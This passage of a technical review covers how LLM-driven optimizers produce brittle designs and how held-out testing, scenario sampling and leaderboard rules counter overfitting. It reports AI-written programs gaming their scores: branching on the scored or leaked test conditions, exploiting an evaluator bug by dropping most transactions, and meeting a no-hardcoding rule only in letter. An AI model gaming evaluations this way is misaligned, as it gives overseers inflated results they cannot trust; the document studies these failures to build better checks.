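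The loss of quality is brittleness, but the slowness arose because the score for this task did not include run time. Adding more workloads to the benchmark would therefore not have penalized the long search. The score has to include run time, and the workloads have to include large clusters, where the extra factor of G adds substantial run time. Time and memory account for 36 of the 49 weaknesses, so many of them may come from a quantity missing from the score. This cannot explain all of them, because the scores for two of the five applications did include run time.

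One of the crashes occurs in a load balancer for LLMs that divide their network into "experts". The balancer makes extra copies of the busiest experts. The original program adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the most load per copy. To save time, AdaEvolve's program ranks the experts once per batch and hands out 20 copies from that list, which assumes there are at least 20 experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read 20. Even when it doesn't crash, the ranking goes out of date within each batch because every new copy changes the loads, and on some workloads the final balance is worse than the original program's.

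### Is one bad workload enough?

For solution quality, an evolved program has a weakness if it does worse than the original on even one valid workload. This is a strict test, as the three cooling controllers from the first section show. Suppose design A is the human original and design B is its replacement. B lowers the expected cost from 16.6 to 15.0 and the cost of a heatwave from 40 to 24, but it has a weakness because it costs 13 on an ordinary day, when A costs 10. If A replaced B instead, A would also have a weakness, because it costs more in a heatwave. A replacement passes only if it does at least as well as the original in every scenario, which a method that gains by specializing will rarely do.

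The human-written programs would fail the same test, since the evolved ones beat them on the benchmark workloads. Counting weaknesses therefore doesn't show which program is better overall. That depends on how often each kind of workload occurs and how much is lost when it does, and there are no frequency estimates for the 49 weaknesses.

Zhou and colleagues also drew workloads at random from the same ranges, with a budget of six hours, and found no quality weaknesses, which suggests that the quality losses may be uncommon. But real workloads are not spread evenly over those ranges. In the load-balancing case, the quality loss grew with the number of experts and layers, so an operator with a very large model could encounter it every day.

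The standard makes more sense for crashes. A scheduler that stops working can take down a whole service, and a slightly better average doesn't make up for that. The standard also suits the worst of the run-time weaknesses, because a program whose work grows with the square of the number of GPUs will be slow on every large cluster. For the six quality losses, an engineer would want to know how likely and how large each loss is before rejecting the program.

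### A stent in a fuller simulation

Unlike software, which can run on a new workload within seconds, a mechanical part usually has to be simulated again, and the second simulation may differ from the first in more than its load. One example is the magnesium stent that Starostina and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra redesign. A stent is a tube of zigzag metal struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp it onto a balloon, move it to the narrowing and inflate the balloon, which bends this stent's struts at 60 places called crowns. Magnesium tolerates less bending than the metals in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent is damaged.

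The score was the 90th percentile of strain over the 60 crowns, so only six crowns could exceed it. Designs also had to stay within limits on the tube's inner width, shortening and volume of metal. To save time, the loop simulated only the expansion.

While developing the loop, Starostina and colleagues obtained a stent design that scored 25% better than the original. A colleague then ran both designs through a fuller model, which simulates crimping the stent before expanding it, accounts for the effect of bending the metal one way and then the other, and tracks the growth of tiny pores. The damage threshold is the share of the volume above which pores begin to merge.

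| Measure | Redesigned stent compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Score in the loop's own simulation | 25% lower strain |
| The same percentile of crown strain in the fuller model | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown in the fuller model | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% lower (1.2% pores, down from 3.4%) |
| Stent diameter at which that spot passes the damage threshold | 16.1 mm, up from 15.2 mm |
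| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed to crimp the stent | About 16% higher |

A little over half of the scored improvement remained outside the scored conditions, and the worst spot improved by far more than the score had suggested. The redesign spread the strain over more of the metal. This improves a score that measures only the most strained crowns, but such a score doesn't count the extra metal pushed past the damage threshold. The crimping force could not affect the score either, because the optimization loop never crimped the stent. In the fuller model, the tips of facing crowns touched when the stent was fully crimped.

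The redesigned stent is a clear improvement if cracks start at the single worst spot, but the case for it is weaker if failure depends on how much of the metal is damaged.

It is also unclear why the gain shrank from 25% to 14%. The fuller model added crimping and used more detailed physics and a different magnesium alloy, so the drop may come from a missing scenario, simulator error or the change of material.

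Starostina and colleagues then ran the finished loop from the beginning and obtained a design that scored 32% better than the original, but they did not test it in the fuller model. It may be more delicate than the earlier design, which used just two crown shapes. The new one corrects 20 crowns individually, mostly with bumps of 0.01 to 0.02 mm, and its inner width is only 0.003 mm above the limit. The simulations ignored manufacturing tolerances, which could easily exceed these amounts.

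On the other hand, those fine corrections barely improved the score. Three quarters of the improvement came in the first round, when the agent changed the shape of every crown. The last two rounds changed the score by less than the noise from rebuilding the same design with a new mesh. If a factory failed to reproduce the tiny bumps, the strain would probably rise very little, but the stent could violate its width limit.

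A conventional optimizer had a similar problem on the same part. Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, a commercial program that reshapes parts, on the original stent and allowed it 15 simulations. Its target was to reduce peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and it did so by 39%. But strain built up in small fixed patches beside those surfaces, and the target did not cover those patches. On the measure used to score the AI agent, Tosca's best design was 10% better than the original, and its later designs scored worse than that one. Starostina and colleagues say an expert might well get better results from Tosca with a different set-up.

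### A score that weighed the conditions badly

A score function that covers every condition that matters can still mislead the search, because it has to combine the results into one number. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) used an LLM-driven loop to improve cosmology algorithms, including one that reconstructs how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. The first version of the score function computed the correlation between the reconstruction and the truth at each length scale, where 1 is perfect, and took a plain average.

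Large scales matter most to astronomers because they preserve traces of sound waves from the early universe, which astronomers use to measure distances. The optimization loop produced algorithms that lost much of their accuracy at these scales in exchange for marginal gains at small ones. Li and colleagues called the algorithms scientifically useless despite their high scores.

An algorithm's average score can rise even as its performance gets worse in the conditions that matter most. Suppose the average covers ten bands of scale, and the two large ones matter most. An algorithm that loses 0.20 in each of those two and gains 0.06 in each of the other eight changes the average by (−0.40 + 0.48)/10 = +0.008.

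Li and colleagues fixed this by penalizing algorithms whose correlation at large scales fell below a minimum, and the search then found balanced algorithms. Running the first version on more simulations would not have helped, because sacrificing large-scale correlation would have raised the score in each of them.

Gallego's geometric mean allowed a milder version of the same trade. In a simulation of magnetism, Opus's program ran 4% slower than the starting program on the two larger of the three scored grids. It still scored 13% higher, which implies it ran about 57% faster on the smallest grid. It was 6% slower on the held-out grid, which was between the two larger grids in size.

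The number of scenarios mattered much less in the cosmology task. The loop scored every algorithm on a single simulated universe, and the best algorithm raised the average correlation from 0.752 to 0.924. Li and colleagues then tested the method on independent simulations and found no evidence of overfitting. One simulation was probably enough because it follows about 134 million particles, so it contains many regions that each test the algorithm slightly differently. The other simulations also used the same physical constants and differed only in their random starting conditions, which made them an easier test than a universe with different constants would have been.

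### From these studies to other AI optimizers

Gallego ran each search once, and Zhou and colleagues tested one program per combination, so both could miss failures that arise only in some runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three search strategies 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On transaction scheduling, which Zhou and colleagues also studied, AdaEvolve's best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled one of every hundred transactions and dropped the other 99. The score function checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

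This is an evaluator bug rather than brittleness, but it shows how repeating a search can favor a rare flaw. Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited the bug, so someone would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and a 44% chance in ten. People who run a search several times keep the highest-scoring program, so they would have picked the broken one whenever it appeared. OpenEvolve's best program was harder to catch because it completed two workloads and dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in a third. Rare brittle designs could also be selected without anyone noticing if they score slightly better than sound ones.

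The length of the search may also matter. Gallego's runs had a few dozen rounds at most, whereas other loops run for thousands and have many more chances to find a narrow trick. Stronger models could raise or lower the rate. The developers of AdaEvolve and Engram agreed with Zhou and colleagues that a stronger optimizer may exploit a benchmark-only score more aggressively. But a more capable model may write better general code. In the task where Gemini got a constant wrong, GPT-5.5 got it right, and its program was still 27 times as fast as the starting program in the held-out scenario. With fewer than 20 wins per model, Gallego's data cannot show a trend.

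None of these studies establishes that AI optimizers produce more brittle designs than people do. To establish that, a study would need to have human programmers tune programs for the same scores, then run those programs on the same held-out tests. The human programs in Zhou and colleagues' study are mostly short, general rules, which makes them hard to beat on unusual workloads. Tosca's stent result comes closest to a comparison under equal conditions, but it covers only one part and one set-up.

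The studies also use different denominators, so their figures should not be averaged. Gallego's 30% is a share of wins, each tested in one new scenario. The 49 weaknesses came from a deliberate search, so their number depends on the search budget, and the stent is a single design. Gallego's figure is the most useful for an engineer with a newly optimized program. If the program will face conditions about as different from the scored ones as Gallego's were, the chance that its gain disappears is about one in three, and one more test run would reveal the loss.

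## How repeated selection inflates a score, and what held-out tests recover

The best design from a long search usually looks better than it is, even if no design contains a shortcut. Every measured score includes some luck, because the scored scenarios suit some designs more than others. The design with the best score has probably been lucky. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. An AI optimizer does this with hundreds or thousands of designs and also uses each score to decide what to try next, which can inflate the final score much further.

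### The luck of the winner

Suppose an optimizer tries 100 designs that are all equally good. It scores each one on N scenarios drawn at random from the conditions of use, and a design's score varies between scenarios with standard deviation σ. The measured score M differs from the true score T by a random error whose typical size is σ/√N, the standard error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the design with the best measured score looks about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. This is 1.45σ with 3 scenarios and 0.46σ with 30.

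| Equally good designs tried | Overrating of the winner, in standard errors | With 3 scenarios | With 30 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49σ | 0.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89σ | 0.28σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45σ | 0.46σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.87σ | 0.59σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.22σ | 0.70σ |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of designs. Increasing the designs from 100 to 10,000 raises it by about half, while cutting the scenarios from 30 to 3 more than triples it.

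Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on normal errors or on equally good designs. Adapted to costs, where lower is better, it compares the winner x* with the design x° that is truly best:

T(x*) − M(x*) ≥ T(x°) − M(x*) ≥ T(x°) − M(x°).

The first step holds because no design has a lower true cost than x°, and the second because no design has a lower measured cost than x*. The last difference averages zero because x° does not depend on which scenarios were drawn. The winner's gap is therefore at least zero on average.

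Real differences between designs reduce how much the winner is overrated, because the best design then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard error apart. They first reported an overrating of 0.22 standard errors, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised this to 0.54. When the true values are two standard errors apart, the best option wins 92% of the time, but the overrating is still 0.21 standard errors.

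The overrating is also smaller when designs share much of their error. If every design runs through the same scenarios, an unusually hot week raises all the costs together and does not affect the ranking. Only the part of the error that differs between designs can help one of them win. In a loop where each design is an edit of an earlier one, that part may be small. If 90% of the error variance is common to all 100 designs, the overrating falls from 2.5 standard errors to 0.8.

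Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate of how good such designs usually are. This corrects the expected performance, but if every design has the same prior and equally noisy scores, the same design still wins. Ben-Haim also points out that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. An engineer can usually avoid that difficulty by scoring the winner again on new scenarios. Oved and colleagues did so for transaction scheduling, where the score function drew one random workload per evaluation and a program could win by getting an easy one.

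### What an optimizer can learn from its scores

The calculations above assume that the list of designs was fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated what can happen when earlier results shape later choices. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so that no rule could predict the label better than a coin toss. They held out half of the records. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was at least one standard error from zero, in the same direction, in both halves, and then predicted each label by a vote of 500 of them. The predictions were right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half and 50% of the time on new data.

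Picking one lucky rule could not have produced that result. With 10,000 held-out records, the standard error of an accuracy is half a percentage point, so the best of 10,000 random rules would score only about 52%. The analyst combined hundreds of small pieces of luck instead. Each chosen attribute leaned the right way in the held-out half by about 1.5 standard errors. When k attributes vote, these leanings add up in proportion to k, but the noise grows only as √k. The expected accuracy on n held-out records is therefore about

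Φ(1.5 · √(k/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 500 and n = 10,000 this gives 63%. An AI optimizer can do the same by finding one edit that happens to help in the first scored scenario and another that helps in the second, and putting both into the next design.

Gallego proves a limit on how far this can go. Let the payoff be a score where higher is better and B the width of its range, so that B = 1 for a speed expressed as a fraction of the hardware's maximum. If the optimizer has received k bits of feedback from N randomly drawn scenarios, then with confidence 1 − β the true payoff is at most r below the measured one, where

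r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

The proof counts the designs that the search could test. With k bits of feedback, an optimizer can see at most 2ᵏ different feedback histories, and if the LLM's random choices are fixed beforehand, each history leads to particular designs. So before anyone draws the scenarios, one could in principle list every design that the search might test, and the list would have at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given entry's measured payoff is more than r too high is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this bound by the length of the list and setting the product equal to β gives the formula, which holds for any optimizer.

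Consider a search of ten rounds that tells the optimizer only whether each new design beat the old one. Then k = 10, and with three scenarios and 95% confidence

r = B · √((11 · 0.693 + 3.00) / 6) = 1.33B.

The margin is wider than the whole range of possible payoffs, so the score guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1B takes about 530 scenarios. Gallego's own loop gave the models much more feedback than this. Each round returned three speeds, each a 64-bit number, for a total of 1,920 bits over ten rounds. The margin is then 14.9B, and reducing it to 0.1B would take about 67,000 scenarios.

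Three scenarios are too few to certify a design, even without a search. For a single design chosen before the test, the same inequality gives a margin of 0.71B with three scenarios, and a margin of 0.1B requires 150. Ten rounds of one-bit feedback raise that requirement to 530, and a thousand rounds raise it to about 35,000.

When the margin is wide, a good score is only weak evidence, but the design may still be good. In Gallego's experiments, 70% of the wins transferred, despite a margin many times wider than the range. The formula also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the conditions of use. Gallego's three sizes per task were a fixed grid, as hand-picked scenarios usually are, so the figure of 14.9B does not strictly apply to them.

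### Why programs are especially exposed

Gallego also shows that a much smaller margin would not be safe in general. This second proof assumes that a program can sort scenarios into m equally likely groups and choose, for each group, whether to do better or worse than a baseline by an amount δ. The optimizer takes the groups in pairs. It submits a program that does better than the baseline in group 1 and worse in group 2, and learns whether that program beats the baseline on the scored scenarios. If it does, more of the scored scenarios belong to group 1 than to group 2.

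After m/2 such comparisons, the optimizer combines the answers into one program that does well in the more common group of every pair and badly in the other. Across all conditions the gains and losses cancel, so the program is no better than the baseline. But its measured payoff is higher by at least

(δ/8) · √(m/N)

on average. With 48 scenarios in 12 groups and the largest δ the proof allows, six comparisons add at least 3 points on a scale of 100. In Gallego's simulation they added 14.

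Programs easily satisfy this assumption, because the evaluator has to pass a program its input size and any other settings, and the program can branch on them. In Gallego's tasks, a program could detect each of the three scored scenarios directly, so no model needed a series of comparisons to find out which conditions were scored.

A physical part cannot detect its test conditions, and an optimizer usually can't adjust it for each condition separately unless it has as much freedom of shape as Drela's airfoils. The first formula still applies to a part without that freedom, but the actual inflation is likely to be far smaller than the formula allows.

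### Fifty-nine fresh scenarios

An engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by finishing the search before testing the final design on new scenarios. Suppose the design fails in a fraction p of the conditions it will meet, where a failure might be overheating, a wrong output or running slower than the program it replaces. The chance that it passes N independent random scenarios is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 4.8% for p = 0.05 and N = 59. So if a design passes all 59, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

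Jose (2023), writing for manufacturers in *Quality Digest*, gives the general rule N = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where N is the number of scenarios that must all pass, C is the confidence and R is the required success rate. At 95% confidence, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 scenarios, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

The number of tests the rule requires does not depend on the number of design variables. The design was fixed before anyone drew the scenarios, so it cannot have adapted to them, and a 456-line program needs the same 59 tests as an airfoil with six variables. When the same scenarios also serve to choose the design, general guarantees require many more of them, with sample sizes that grow at least in proportion to the number of decision variables (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, 2013).

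The test would catch design A, the first of the three cooling controllers described earlier. If a cost above 30 counts as a failure, A fails in every heatwave, which means on 10% of days. It would have only a 0.2% chance of passing on all 59 random days. Designs B and C never exceed 30, so they would always pass.

However, a sound design can fail this test: one with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 scenarios. Engineers can reduce this risk by running more scenarios and allowing some failures. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the 59-run version as common in nuclear safety analysis but recommend 153 runs for their own laboratory's simulations. In a pass-or-fail test, 153 runs with up to three failures support the same claim about the 5% rate, and the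 design with a 1% failure rate has only a 7% chance of failing the test.

The claim also depends on how the engineer draws the scenarios. Fifty-nine consecutive days in spring are neither independent nor representative, and design A could pass all of them. The test also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures may be. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) drew 58 random values, noted the largest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 224 of the repeats, the largest value exceeded the largest from the first draw. Before any values are drawn, two samples of the same size are equally likely to contain the higher maximum, so the worst result in a test is not necessarily the worst possible result.

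Gallego's held-out tests used one scenario per task. A failure demonstrates a condition in which the gain is lost, but a pass rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

### Testing again after a failure

The risk of accepting an unsound design grows each time the engineer revises a failed design and tests again, even with 59 new scenarios per test. If ten designs in a row each have a failure rate just above 5%, the probability that at least one passes is about 39%. To hold the overall risk at 5%, each test needs 104 scenarios for ten attempts, or 194 for a thousand. Alamo and colleagues study procedures of this kind, in which the validation set grows slightly with every new candidate.

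The engineer could even use the same 104 scenarios for all ten attempts, as long as each test returns only "pass" or "fail" and the search stops at the first pass. Every answer before then is "fail", so the answers can't steer the search towards particular scenarios. But engineers usually look at which scenario failed and repair the design for it. The repair is sensible, but it turns the held-out scenario into a scored one, so a later pass on the same 104 scenarios no longer supports the 5% claim.

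Dwork and colleagues devised a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, for analysts who want to go back to the same held-out data many times. Applied to an optimizer, it would work as follows:

1. The optimizer has full access to the scored scenarios. Only a separate program can see the held-out ones.
2. For each design, that program compares the average scores on the two sets.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, the program returns the score from the scored set. The optimizer learns only that the two roughly agree.
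4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, this kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out half of the random-label data. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

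The method suits large data sets better than computationally demanding simulations. For ten queries, an accuracy of 0.1 and a budget of one, the theorem's settings require about a million held-out scenarios. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings, which they say the proof does not cover, but they still had 10,000 held-out records. Few engineers could run 10,000 simulations of a stent or a data centre.

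*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method that reveals less feedback, designed for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old score. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the set amount is 0.1, the published score can rise only about ten times. By Blum and Hardt's count, the feedback over 1,000 rounds is then at most about 180 bits, versus 1,000 bits for a loop that reports every comparison. By the counting argument above, this cuts the number of scenarios needed for a margin of 0.1B from about 35,000 to about 6,500, although the Ladder's rounding adds an error of up to 0.1B.

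Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack. They submitted random guesses for 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, and then combined the high-scoring guesses into a majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard gave the vote a strongly inflated score, although the vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder's score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random guess.

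Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a competition platform. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, which had already shown little overfitting. They suggest that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule, which may also explain why reused validation sets have done so little damage in machine learning.

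An AI optimizer could adopt a version of the rule with almost no extra work. It would run the new design and the current best on the same scenarios, compute the difference between their scores on each, and accept the new design only if the average improvement exceeds one standard error of those differences. Gallego's loop accepted any improvement, however small. A stricter rule would sometimes reject real but small gains, and hiding the detailed scores would also give the LLM less information about what to fix.

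*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If fifty agents pool their results but each has its own Ladder, they would need roughly fifty times as many scenarios. Sharing one Ladder across the whole team avoids this.

### Keeping the held-out conditions hidden

Fresh scenarios give a valid test only if the optimizer didn't know them in advance. Three of Gallego's task descriptions revealed the held-out condition. To find out whether this had caused the special branches in some winning programs, Gallego reran all three models on those tasks, once with the original text and once with the held-out condition removed, for 18 new runs.

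With the original text, four of the nine winning programs contained a branch for the held-out condition. All four branches disappeared when Gallego removed the information about that condition. One new branch appeared in a program by GPT-5.5, which handled several output sizes for a hash function, including the hidden size of 32 bytes. That size is a published standard, so the model could guess it. The program was fast at every size, and its gain carried over to the held-out condition.

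The effect on the test results is much less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test with the original text and eight without the information. Gallego emphasizes a task from cryptography in which the scored scenarios use arithmetic modulo 3,329 and the held-out one uses 8,380,417. The held-out speeds, relative to the starting program, were:

| Model | Held-out condition in the text | Held-out condition removed |
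|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |

GPT-5.5's result fits Gallego's explanation that the leaked number had concealed a failure to generalize. But the other two models did better without the number, and each cell of the table comes from one run. The experiment is good evidence that models use leaked test conditions, but it can't establish how much such leaks inflate the pass rate.

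The most important rule Gallego draws from these cases is to hide values that a model cannot guess. Removing a number from the text is not enough if it comes from a short public list, such as the moduli in cryptographic standards or the powers of two. Two of Gallego's tests caught specialized programs only because the hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two.

A theorem supports this rule for programs that name particular values. If no single value has a probability above q, and a program has special branches for at most L values, the expected inflation is at most

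2δL · √(q/N).

For 128 branches, 2,048 scenarios and sizes spread over about 100,000 possible values, the limit is 0.018δ. If there were only 128 possible values, Gallego's attack would gain about 0.14δ.

Programs can get around this limit by branching on ranges instead of single values. In another simulation, branching on equally likely ranges gained almost fifty times as much as branching on single values. Unguessable sizes also offer no protection against programs that rely on a property of the data. The bucket-sorting programs described earlier never checked a size, so only a change in the data's distribution could expose them.

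The held-out test should measure performance as well as correctness. All nine programs that Gallego classed as tuned to the scored conditions gave correct outputs in the held-out scenario, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them, but eight were slower than the starting program.

Instructions and code reviews help less than one might hope. One task description prohibited hard-coding the scored settings as constants. The winning program met this rule by reading the setting at run time, then branched on its value. A simple text search finds such branches, and Gallego recommends running one because it takes almost no effort. But it would have missed the lookup table described earlier, which had no such branch.

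Gallego also advises reporting why each design failed along with the failure rate, since a design needs no repair when its gain disappears because the hardware is already at its limit.

### After a design fails

A held-out test can reject a brittle design but does not supply a better one, though sometimes an earlier version will do. Gallego went back through three runs and tested the saved programs in the held-out scenario. The scored and held-out results rose together until a version included a shortcut. After that, either the held-out result fell below that of the starting program or the output became wrong. Returning to the version before the shortcut would have kept part of the gain. An engineer who chooses a version this way has used the held-out scenario to select the design, and needs new scenarios to measure how good it is.

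Going back to an earlier design works only if the search produced a sound one. A held-out test will expose cooling controller A's weakness in a heatwave, but by then a loop that scores only ordinary days may have discarded B or never proposed anything like it. The search can favour B only if it also scores designs on hotter days.

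## Averaging over a sample of scenarios

The simplest remedy for a score that covers too few conditions is to cover more of them. The score function runs each candidate in N scenarios and returns a weighted average of the costs:

M(x) = w₁ · f(x, s₁) + … + w_N · f(x, s_N),

where the weights add up to 1. If someone picked the scenarios by hand, each weight should reflect how often that condition occurs. If the scenarios are random draws from the conditions of use, every weight is 1/N, because common conditions already turn up more often.

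For the three cooling controllers, weighting the cost in each of the four kinds of weather by its probability makes the score equal to the expected cost, so the loop picks B instead of A. B costs 3 more than A on an ordinary day but 16 less in a heatwave. Only the score function has to change, though each candidate needs four simulations instead of one.

### Choosing the scenarios

Engineers often pick a handful of conditions by judgment, typically the centre of the operating range and a few points near its edges. This limits the number of simulations, but an optimizer can tailor a sufficiently flexible design to each fixed point separately, as happened with Drela's bumps and the special branches in Gallego's GPU programs.

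A random sample of scenarios is harder for an optimizer to exploit because it has no regular gaps. But small random samples tend to clump, so many engineers use a space-filling design such as a Latin hypercube. For N scenarios, this method divides the range of each condition into N equal slices and places exactly one scenario in each slice. Twenty scenarios cover twenty different temperatures and twenty different loads. The draws are no longer independent, so guarantees that assume independence don't strictly apply.

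Field data, such as last year's weather or a log of real requests, preserve patterns that a random generator might miss. For example, hot days come in runs and often coincide with expensive electricity. But field data include only conditions that occurred during the recording period.

Design codes for bridges, aircraft and wind turbines list the load cases that a structure must survive. Each case combines an operating state with conditions such as wind speed and sea state. The lists draw on long experience with familiar types of structure, so they may omit a case that only an unusual design would fail.

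An AI agent can also choose the scenario. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) gave an agent short descriptions of 50 objects and had it decide where each one is held and what loads act on it. For a park bench, the agent loaded the seat and backrest and fixed the four feet. Choosing and solving one loading case took 6.5 minutes and cost $1.30 per object on average. Two panels of LLM reviewers graded the work, and both gave the supports and loads a high grade for only 24 of the 50 objects. Agreement between the panels was only slight to fair. An agent can draft a list of load cases cheaply, but an engineer should review it before an optimizer uses it.

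### Wings scored at several flight conditions

Since Drela's experiments, aircraft designers have tested multi-condition scores on much more detailed models. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins optimized the wing of an airliner about the size of a Boeing 777, with 720 movable points describing its shape. They first scored the wing at a single cruise condition, then by its average drag over five: the original condition, two with lift 10% higher or lower, and two with the Mach number 0.01 higher or lower.

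The five-condition wing had about two counts (0.0002 in drag coefficient) more drag than the single-condition wing at the original cruise condition, a loss of roughly 1%. It had a weak shock wave in all five conditions, whereas the single-condition wing had none at cruise, but it performed much better away from cruise.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the wings by multiplying the Mach number by the ratio of lift to drag, which indicates how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. The five-condition wing did as well as the single-condition wing by this measure, with a peak of 14.47 against 14.46, both up from 13.90 for the original. The single-condition wing had no advantage at its peak because it had been scored at a condition slightly away from it. The five-condition wing also stayed within 1% of its peak over a wider range of speeds and lift.

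The loss can be much larger when the conditions differ more, and it then depends heavily on the weights. Mangano and Martins (2020), in *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization for Subsonic and Supersonic Regimes*, designed airfoils for a supersonic business jet. An airfoil scored only at Mach 1.45 had 240.7 counts of drag at that speed. Including slower flight in the score gave these results:

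| Weights in the score | Drag at Mach 1.45 | Drag at Mach 0.95 | Drag at Mach 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 307.5 | 264.8 | 81.7 |
| 85%, 10% and 5%, as on a Paris–New York flight | 244.2 | 277.6 | 434.9 |

The airfoil lost 28% at its main speed with equal weights and only 1.5% with weights that matched the route, but with the route weights its drag in slow flight was more than five times as high. The route weights suit an operator who flies that route as planned. An aircraft that often has to circle near its destination would need slow flight weighted more heavily.

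Mangano and Martins also designed a version to fly over land at Mach 1.15, so its score did not include Mach 0.95. At Mach 0.95 it had 293.0 counts of drag, compared with 310.8 for the starting airfoil and 277.6 for the one scored at that speed. Its drag reduction at Mach 0.95 was therefore slightly more than half of that achieved by including the speed in the score.

### Fixed conditions or new ones at every step

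*Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* (Li, Huyse and Padula, 2001) proved a version of Drela's rule that the number of conditions should grow with the number of design variables. When an optimizer has minimized the weighted average drag over r fixed conditions by changing m variables, the weighted gradients of drag at those conditions sum to zero, so they span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, some change of shape therefore leaves the drag at all r conditions the same to first order. A small step t in that direction raises drag at the scored conditions only in proportion to t², but it can lower drag at an unscored condition in proportion to t. Preventing the optimizer from missing such an improvement takes at least m + 1 conditions.

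The proof does not show how large the missed improvement is, and it may be small. Lyu and colleagues optimized a wing with 720 variables at five conditions, far fewer than the 721 the rule requires, but the wing still performed well between and around those conditions.

Redrawing the conditions during the search is another way to avoid fitting a few fixed points. Li, Huyse and Padula compared the two approaches on an airfoil problem like the one described earlier, with 20 variables and four scored speeds. One run kept the speeds fixed. The other shifted them randomly at every step, a technique that Huyse and Lewis had proposed. A check at 24 speeds gave these reductions in drag from the starting airfoil:

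| Method | Smallest reduction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed speeds | 46.2% | 81.1% |
| Four speeds, shifted at every step | 49.6% | 82.6% |
| Four fixed speeds, with a similar percentage reduction sought at each | 1.4% | 69.7% |

Scoring at four fixed speeds left visible dips in the drag curve at those speeds. Shifting the speeds removed the dips without adding flow calculations per step. The cautious method described earlier, shown in the last row, produced a smooth airfoil with more drag than the other two across the whole range. Dips at the scored conditions are a sign of overfitting, but a design with dips can still perform better at every speed than one without them.

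An AI optimizer can do the same by drawing new input sizes, seeds or weather in each round. It should also rerun the current best design on each new draw to keep the comparison fair, which roughly doubles the number of simulations per round.

Sampling the conditions from a distribution can also work better than using a fixed list. Bank, in *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, optimized a low-speed airfoil over randomly sampled flight speeds and compared it with one designed for a fixed set. The airfoil optimized over sampled speeds was no better at the speeds in the fixed set, but had at least 32% less drag at other conditions.

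Robotics researchers call this approach domain randomization. They train a controller in a simulator while varying properties such as friction, mass, sensor delay and lighting from one trial to the next. The controller cannot rely on any single value, so it has a better chance of working on a real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, while ranges that are too wide may make the controller overly cautious. Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024), at NASA, apply a similar idea to controllers tuned on a set of scenarios. They perturb the values that define each scenario and require the controller to meet its specifications for the perturbed versions too, which prevents it from fitting only the original set.

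### A floating wind foundation and its load cases

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM agent to design the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The agent ran one conventional optimizer to find the layout and another to set the thickness and diameter of each member. It changed the set-up when a simulation failed or a design broke a rule.

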